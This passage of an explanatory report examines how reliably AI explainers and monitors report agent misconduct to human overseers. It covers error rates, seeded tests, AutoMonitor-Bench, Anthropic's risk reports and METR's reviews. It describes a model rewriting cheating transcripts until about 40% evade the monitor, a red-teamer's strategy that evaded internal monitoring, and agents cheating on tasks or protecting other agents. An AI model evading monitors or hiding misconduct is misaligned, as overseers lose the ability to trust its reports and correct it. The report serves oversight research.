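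The summary that never mentioned a backup would get a perfect score on this measure, because everything in it was true. So the developer also has to measure omissions, weighted by how serious they are. Before anyone reads the explainer's account, reviewers list the facts an overseer would need to know about the run and give each one a weight. They might give 10 points to the permanent loss of 152 records, 3 to the deletion and 1 to the final search. The summary includes the deletion and the search but omits the permanent loss, which accounts for 10 of the 14 points, or 71%. Reviewers will disagree about the weights, but a plain count also weights the facts, by treating the lost records as no more important than the final search.

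The miss rate is the share of bad runs that get a clean report, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound runs that get a report of a problem. To calculate either from written accounts, the developer needs a rule for what counts as reporting a problem. An account that ends with "260 records written" contains evidence of the failed backup, but few overseers would act on it. One practical rule is to count a problem as reported only if someone who read just the account would then open the transcript.

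The most direct test is whether overseers make better decisions with the explainer's accounts than without them. The developer has two similar groups of overseers review the same runs for the same amount of time. One group gets only the transcripts, and the other also gets the accounts. If the second group approves just as many bad runs and rejects just as many sound ones, the accounts haven't helped, however accurate they are.

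Ratings of fluency or satisfaction are easier to collect than test results but are poor substitutes for them. In the exam experiment, the people who found the reasoning helpful were worse at judging the answers. Confident wording kept readers from noticing errors but did little to change how much trust they reported. Readers also can't lower their rating of an explanation for omitting something they never learned about.

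### What a clean report is worth

The probability that a run with a clean report was sound depends on the explainer's error rates and on how common misconduct is. Suppose 1 run in 100 involves serious misconduct. The table compares two explainers over 10,000 runs. Both raise false alarms on 5% of sound runs, but one reports 80% of the misconduct and the other only 30%.

| | Reports 80% | Reports 30% |
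|---|---|---|
| Bad runs reported | 80 | 30 |
| Bad runs given a clean report | 20 | 70 |
| Sound runs wrongly reported | 495 | 495 |
| Sound runs given a clean report | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Chance of misconduct after a warning | 13.9% | 5.7% |
| Chance of misconduct after a clean report | 0.21% | 0.74% |

The last row follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

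P(misconduct, given a clean report) = pm ÷ (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Here p is the share of runs with misconduct, m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate. For the better explainer, this gives 0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.9405), or about 0.2%.

A clean report from the better explainer therefore cuts the chance of misconduct from 1% to about 0.2%. A clean report from the weaker explainer cuts it only to about 0.7%, even though the two reports might be identical. A warning from the better explainer raises the chance to about 14%. About six out of seven such warnings are false, but a 14% chance of serious misconduct is still a good reason to open the transcript.

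Even the better explainer gives clean reports on 20 bad runs. A company might accept that if the agents were skipping tests, but not if they were stealing passwords.

The value of p is often uncertain and can vary a lot between tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mentions a set of long software tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. If p is 10%, a clean report from the better explainer still leaves a 2.3% chance of misconduct.

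A clean report is also stronger evidence of good conduct than the absence of a warning, because a run without a warning may never have been read. If the better explainer reads only a random quarter of the runs, it will report 20 of the 100 bad ones, and a run without a warning still has a 0.8% chance of misconduct. At worst, nothing is reading the runs. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons content were off for 133 million contractor exchanges over eleven months, so the lack of flags in that period was no evidence that the exchanges were harmless.

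### Random checks and planted cases

People can look for misses by rereading a random sample of the runs that received clean reports. With the better explainer, about 1 in 470 of these runs contains misconduct. Someone who checks 100 of them has a 19% chance of finding at least one miss, and would need to check about 1,400 for a 95% chance. At half an hour per transcript, that would take 700 hours, and the reader might still overlook the misconduct. Random checks are a very slow way to measure such a low rate, but they are still useful because they can turn up problems that nobody thought to test for.

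Evaluators can plant transcripts with known misconduct, which researchers call seeded cases, among the ordinary ones and count how many the explainer reports. This measures the miss rate much faster than random checks do, because every seeded case contains misconduct the explainer could miss, whereas nearly all randomly checked runs are sound.

An explainer that reports all 300 seeded cases could still have a miss rate above zero. If it missed 1% of cases on average, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300. A higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so statisticians would call 1% the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. When a test finds no misses, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, but the approximation is poor for very small tests. With five cases, it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%.

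This bound applies only to misconduct like the seeded cases. Suppose half of the real misconduct is of a kind the test didn't include, and the explainer misses 70% of that half. Its overall miss rate is then at least 35%, even though the test's upper bound was about 1%.

The bound also fails if the explainer can recognise a test. Seeded transcripts may contain invented companies or unusually obvious crimes, and an explainer that detects these signs may scrutinise them more closely than ordinary transcripts. A model that tends to protect other agents might report honestly in just these cases. Adding more seeded cases of the same kind doesn't help, because the explainer can recognise those too. Editing real transcripts makes the cases more realistic, and the developer can check whether the explainer can tell them from untouched ones.

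### AutoMonitor-Bench

In January 2026, researchers published a large set of known cases for testing monitors. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, collected 1,505 pairs of responses, 3,010 in all. Each pair has one response that misbehaves and one that doesn't. The misbehaviour falls into three categories:

- Safety and permission violations, such as harmful answers or insecure code.
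- Sycophancy and bias, where a misleading cue leads the model to a wrong answer. The researchers kept only cases where the same model had answered correctly without the cue.
- Specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole to look successful without doing the task. Two experts had to agree on each case.

Among 22 models tested as monitors, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). A monitor that flagged everything would miss nothing, so a low miss rate means little without the false alarm rate.

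In one condition, the monitors only had to say whether a response misbehaved. In another, they also had to quote evidence whenever they flagged one. For safety and permission violations, requiring quotations led the monitors to miss fewer real violations but sharply increased their false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that the monitors read too much into suspicious text that was easy to quote. For sycophancy and bias, the requirement helped little and the monitors still missed many cases, perhaps because a cue's influence is spread across the reasoning instead of appearing in one passage. For specification gaming, the requirement tended to widen the differences between models.

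The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be a better monitor. After training on insecure code, its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. A developer who tested it only on insecure code would have thought it nearly perfect, but it missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks. Even after training on the full set of 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training.

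The benchmark is a limited test of explainers. Half of its responses contain misbehavior, far more than an overseer would normally see, and many are short answers rather than long agent runs. The researchers also mostly chose cheaper models. Most importantly, the monitors gave only a verdict and at most a quotation, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether they would have described the misconduct accurately.

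### Why Anthropic trusts its monitors

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, says the company's trust in Claude models to evaluate and monitor other Claude models rests "primarily on dozens of hours of human review of their outputs". Anthropic adds that Opus 4.5, one of the models it used as an evaluator, had behaved as expected in real use.

Dozens of hours of reading transcripts are enough to expose a monitor that often makes obvious mistakes, but not one that misses rare misconduct. At half an hour each, a person could read 120 transcripts in 60 hours. If all 120 had clean reports and none contained misconduct, the reader could conclude only that fewer than about 2.5% of the monitor's clean reports were wrong. If 1% of runs contain misconduct, even a monitor that never flags anything would meet that standard, because only 1% of its clean reports would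 be wrong.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives more detail about the human review. Researchers chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by text search, or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. This matters because transcripts that Claude selects are unlikely to reveal what Claude overlooks. They found few important misses and no sign that the models had deliberately altered scores.

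Anthropic's other main evidence comes from seeded tests. In February the supervisor model caught all five attacks that staff had inserted into real runs, but with so few cases its true miss rate could have been as high as 45%.

The April tests were broader, and some results were worse. A monitor that read only the agent's output, including its reasoning, flagged 72% of artificial misaligned examples. Another monitor, which also saw the prompts, detected 87% of the cases in a difficult benchmark. Its detection rate fell to 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came before the case, and to 32% when another 200,000 came after it. Anthropic considers the last condition less realistic because in practice it runs the monitor many times during a transcript. On Anthropic's own set of cases, the monitor still caught 87% after 400,000 harmless tokens.

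Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of cheating to test whether they could evade the monitor used during training. A single attempt lowered detection, but not by enough to hide any of the tested kinds of cheating. When Mythos Preview could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% of the transcripts no longer triggered a severe alert.

A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI use, and the best strategy almost always evaded them. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit such weaknesses unless someone told it about them, but concedes that its defences depend partly on keeping the details secret.

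The stage that produces summaries for human reviewers has had much less testing. Anthropic planted five transcripts in one day's traffic, and four reached the reviewers. With one miss in five, the true miss rate could be as high as 66%. The company also regularly changes the filters in this stage without measuring how many real cases they now remove. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many jobs on a computing cluster. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage didn't pass them on to a person, probably because it focused on more dangerous kinds of conduct.

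Later tests suggest that this stage can lose many real cases. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, the blogger thezvi notes that the second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold but lost most of the real cases in two of the tests. Suppose the better explainer in the earlier example had a second stage that kept 40% of its correct warnings and cut its false ones 185-fold. The overseer would receive 32 correct warnings and about three false ones, so a warning would be right 92% of the time. But a run without a warning would still have a 0.7% chance of misconduct, nearly the same as with the weaker explainer. Such losses are much more dangerous if they follow a pattern. If they are random, as thezvi points out, an agent that misbehaves repeatedly will eventually be caught.

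### What outside reviewers said

In its March 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic outcomes from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was less convinced by some of the evidence. For example, Anthropic had put Claude in invented situations where it was monitoring another copy of itself and might be tempted to ignore bad behaviour, and had seen nothing concerning. METR expected models to recognise that such situations were artificial, and called the results "not very informative without further investigation". Anthropic had acknowledged that the tests were small and that another Claude model did most of the grading.

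METR recommended using several different models for important reviews and, ideally, having people check the models' judgements. It also advised Anthropic to test its review processes with deliberate attacks and to extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of actions towards 100%. In an earlier review, METR (2025) had already said that Anthropic's conclusions about the reliability of monitoring "may be overconfident".

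METR saw the unredacted report and could question Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March review, but METR says the only change was rewording one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic trains its models.

Anthropic has since acted on some of this advice. By April it was monitoring a much larger share of its coding agents' work, and METR's employee had carried out the three-week attack exercise. People were reading about 50 transcripts a week, up from 20. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. But both April monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so they could still share blind spots with each other and with the Claude agents they monitored.

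In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing its recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi notes that the trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

Those incidents also cast doubt on the claim that Anthropic would notice serious misconduct by its models. Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI disclosed its own. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. Part of the problem was that the monitoring described in April left out most test runs.

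Anthropic's later scan found its four known incidents again. This was in effect a seeded test with four cases, and a scan that misses half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of passing it. Anthropic also already knew what the incidents looked like when it ran the scan.

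## Which designs make overseers less dependent on the explainer?

Testing can show a developer how often an explainer errs, but it doesn't help an overseer who is reading an incorrect report. The overseer needs a way to get the facts without relying on the explainer's prose. Several designs provide one, but each catches only some kinds of error.

### Links from each claim to the log

In the simplest design, every claim in the explanation links to the log entry that supports it. In the database run, a reader who followed the link from the claim that the agent had backed up 412 accounts would find the backup tool's disk-full error. The claim about the invented backup test would have no entry to link to, so the software could mark it as unsupported. Software can also check that any words the explainer quotes appear in the entry it cites. Passi and Singh similarly ask builders to let users click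 on part of an agent's output and see the steps behind it.

Links help overseers catch misreadings and inventions but not omissions, so the summary that never mentioned a backup would still pass. Links can also backfire if nobody opens them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate. Links are easy to build, but overseers may not open them, so it makes sense to print the cited entry beside the claim.

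### Lists that no language model wrote

Ordinary software can copy a list of actions from the log, which guards against both omissions and planted text. It can also apply fixed rules to the log. For example, a rule that no agent may delete more records than it has backed up would have stopped the database run at its third step. Mitchell and colleagues propose automatic checks like this for anything that requires no judgement. They also suggest comparing summaries with the raw list of actions to find runs where the agent's account differs from what it did.

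The biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed had a good example of a check that takes seconds and requires no explanation from the agent. An agent had to classify moments in a video as "stance", when a fly's leg was on the ground, or "swing", when it was in the air. The lead researcher looked at a plot of the positions of the left and right leg tips. A walking fly moves its legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has already gone wrong in the analysis.

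Such checks can still miss errors in the same task. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame, even though the code runs without errors and the plot looks right. A fixed check catches only the mistakes that somebody anticipated, and experts have to write new checks for each kind of task. Printing the whole log is easier than writing checks, but Passi and Singh warn that a scrolling list of tool calls does little to help a user notice that the agent has kept a false result.

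### Evidence before the narrative

An overseer who reads the explanation first will probably interpret the log in light of it. To prevent this, the software can show a few key facts, ask the overseer for a provisional judgement, and only then reveal the explanation. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment. In the invoice fraud, an overseer who had first seen that the log contained no approval would be more likely to question the explainer's claim that accounts had confirmed the change.

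A very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests why the order matters. Four people read the same AI-written critique of a paper submitted to a machine learning conference, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages were close, at 5.25 and 5.75, but the people who read the critique disagreed much less, and disagreement between reviewers is a useful sign that a case needs a closer look. With so few people, this could be due to chance. All four found the task easier than writing a full review, which helps explain why people might prefer to work this way.

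Pre-commitment takes time and works best with evidence that a person can absorb quickly, such as a single command or a list of ten actions. Nobody can form a view of a million-token transcript before reading a summary. Users may also resist pre-commitment, since Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

### A model that argues the other side

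A company can also have a second model argue against the first. OpenAI tested an early version of this by training a model called CriticGPT to point out flaws in code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, so that the right answer was known. The contractors then rated competing critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

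Reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code that contained ChatGPT's own mistakes. The model also caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques tended to include more real bugs and more nonexistent ones.

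In another test, contractors started from the critic's draft and edited it. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews that people wrote alone. The contractors deleted the critic's comments more often than they added new ones, so they seem to have mainly filtered out invented bugs while still depending on the critic to find real ones. The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues warn that they don't represent the work of future agents.

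Debate goes further by having two copies of a model argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three short turns. In the comparison condition, one copy argued for a single statement, which was false half the time.

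| What people read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single advocate is the closest parallel to an explainer, and it didn't help. This comparison is unfavorable to explainers, because a real one is right much more than half the time. Debate helped, but accuracy was still only 57.6%, modestly better than guessing. The starting score was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to hold a false belief about the topic. Voting raised accuracy further, but discussing the debate in a group did not.

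After a debate, participants were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, which they did for only about a quarter of judgements. An overseer could therefore treat doubt after a debate as a reason to open the transcript.

Replacing the human judge with a cheaper model would be risky. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Most of the other models showed no clear gain.

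One model could give the usual account of an agent's run while another cited log entries to argue that the agent had done something wrong. In the stolen-credentials case, where the second opinion excused the agent, an analyst told to argue for the most serious reading might have alerted the investigators to the deception. This design is untested on agent runs, as neither OpenAI's study nor Carro's used agent transcripts. Most runs are sound, so a model that must always accuse the agent would make many weak or invented charges. A company could limit these by using the design only for runs with serious consequences. Choosing the two models from different developers would somewhat reduce the mistakes they share.

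### Showing the choices the agent made unasked

An account can describe every action correctly and still hide an assumption. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) imagine a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes all the children live in the state and finds the correct price for residents. The teacher checks the agent's steps, finds no mistake, and has to pay a surcharge at the door.

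Researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, tested a display that shows the alternatives an agent didn't choose. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics and gave them two questions about data, one of which was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Each question had nine defensible analyses, with results that ranged from negative to positive. For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with a grid showing the choices behind each. Participants estimated the answer to each question before and after seeing the analyses.

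The researchers measured how far a displayed result moved people:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (displayed result − initial estimate)

The weight someone gives a result is the fraction of the distance they move from their starting estimate towards it. Someone who starts at 2, sees a result of 10 and moves to 8 has a weight of 0.75, while someone who ignores the result has a weight of 0. Seeing several analyses reduced the average weight on an extreme result by 0.28, a standardised effect of −0.63. People who saw several analyses also made final estimates closer to the middle of the nine results, but they took about 138 seconds longer on the review and rated the task 0.67 points more complex on a 9-point scale. Nine analyses seemed to offer little advantage over three, though the study was too small to be sure.

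People rarely thought of alternatives without help. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the variables or the statistical model. This is a good reason to show overseers alternatives instead of expecting them to supply their own. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the researchers deliberately chose single results that would mislead, and human experts had worked out the alternatives in advance. An explainer that shares the agent's assumption may not detect that there was a choice to report.

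Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested a tool that reveals such choices while the agent is still working. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. A second model reads the run and writes short cards about decisions the user never specified, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. Each card can show the code or reasoning it is based on. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, so a user who dislikes a decision has to send the agent a new instruction.

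Sixteen employees of a large technology company used agents to build small web tools or make videos, once with Sidecar and once without.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the agent | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (1–7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered new alternatives (1–7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
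| Mental demand (1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With Sidecar, six participants noticed decisions they didn't want before the agent had finished. One saw from the cards what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in because they wanted a different one. Without Sidecar, the same person understood what the agent was doing only when the finished screen appeared. Participants didn't wait any longer with Sidecar, so the main drawback was the mental effort it took. Some of that effort went into suggestions that looked too far ahead or arrived too quickly. The cards also suited some people better than others. A designer with no coding background had no use for cards about an algorithm, because she had deliberately left that to the agent.

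However, Sidecar is itself an explainer, and many participants said they paid more attention to it than to the agent's code. Pu and colleagues report what people noticed and how they felt, but not how many important decisions the cards missed or misdescribed. In the web tasks, both the agent and the model behind the cards were Google's Gemini models, so they may have shared blind spots. Sidecar could therefore make people more aware of the agent's choices but also more dependent on a second model to select which choices they see. Novelty may also have helped Sidecar's results, as five participants mentioned it.

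In the Magentic-UI study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful gain in accuracy from listing an agent's assumptions next to its answer. The path maps may have worked better because they showed what would have happened under a different choice. The teacher can easily skim past "the agent assumed the children are residents", but can see why the assumption matters from "non-residents pay more, and this price is for residents".

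An account should also report what the explainer looked for and failed to find. In the invoice case, the line "No message from accounts appears in the log" would have exposed the fraud by making the omission visible to the overseer. The explainer should state where it searched, because a search can miss evidence that exists, as the first attempt to trace the Hugging Face agents' messages did.

### Where to spend human reading time

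The designs described so far all select what the overseer sees. Overseers can also read whole transcripts, chosen without the explainer's help, which is the only design that can reveal a problem nobody anticipated. The biology laboratory's scientists caught the single-fly shortcut by going through the run itself.

Overseers can't read everything. Passi and Singh accept this and ask for transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive". Overseers then have to decide which transcripts are most worth reading. Suppose an overseer can read 20 transcripts a week, which takes about ten hours, and has the explainer from the earlier example that reports 80% of misconduct. On average, 20 runs with warnings would contain about 2.8 cases of misconduct, compared with about 0.04 in 20 runs with clean reports.

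An overseer who reads only the explainer's warnings learns only about misconduct that the explainer already recognises. A sensible plan would be to spend most of the review hours on warnings and on runs where the agent could do irreversible harm, such as deleting data or moving money, regardless of what the explainer reports about those runs. The remaining hours would go to a random sample of runs.

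Readers also need to be able to act on what they find. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. To avoid this, they want organisations to decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its passwords or require it to redo the work, and to give those people time and training. They also recommend different evidence for different readers. An expert on a high-stakes task probably needs the detailed log, while a novice may do better with alerts and a simplified summary.

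### Keeping overseers able to judge

All of these designs assume that the overseer can recognise a mistake when the evidence is on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents erodes this ability, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argues that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared for the rare failures they are there to handle. Someone who approves an agent's code all day writes less of their own and gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot a subtle bug.

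They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve accounts that read smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes and train agents on them, the agents will produce smoother accounts, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

The evidence for lasting skill loss is only suggestive. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on older kinds of automation, developers' reports of feeling bored and distant from their code, and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this directly measures how well people who oversee agents keep their skills over several years. In Anthropic's approval test, people refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but that looks more like fatigue or habit than lost expertise.

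Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that adapting to agents is harder, though not impossible, because users have to authorise an agent's actions while keeping track of a changing plan, whereas a search engine returns results for them to judge. They partly agree with another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the task.

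Some proposed remedies change the overseers' work itself. Overseers would regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs. Nobody would review output if they stood to benefit from approving it. Employers could also plant known errors among the agent's results and give overseers who miss them a rest or more training.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had made wrong on purpose. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, including 29% of those that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. They also wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. Even attentive specialists may therefore miss many errors, and an employer who tested overseers with planted errors and expected a perfect score would be punishing people for ordinary performance. Mitchell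 and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure instead of overseeing well.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and stay alert to automation bias. In June 2026, the European Parliament voted for changes to the Act that delayed these duties without altering them. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes only provided more time. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the duties for high-risk systems in eight listed areas, including employment and education, now apply from 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until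 August 2028.

Many agents, including most that write code, will probably fall outside those categories. Where the duty applies, a company could appoint an overseer, warn them about automation bias and still give them only the explainer's summary. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether an overseer can realistically meet them at each decision.
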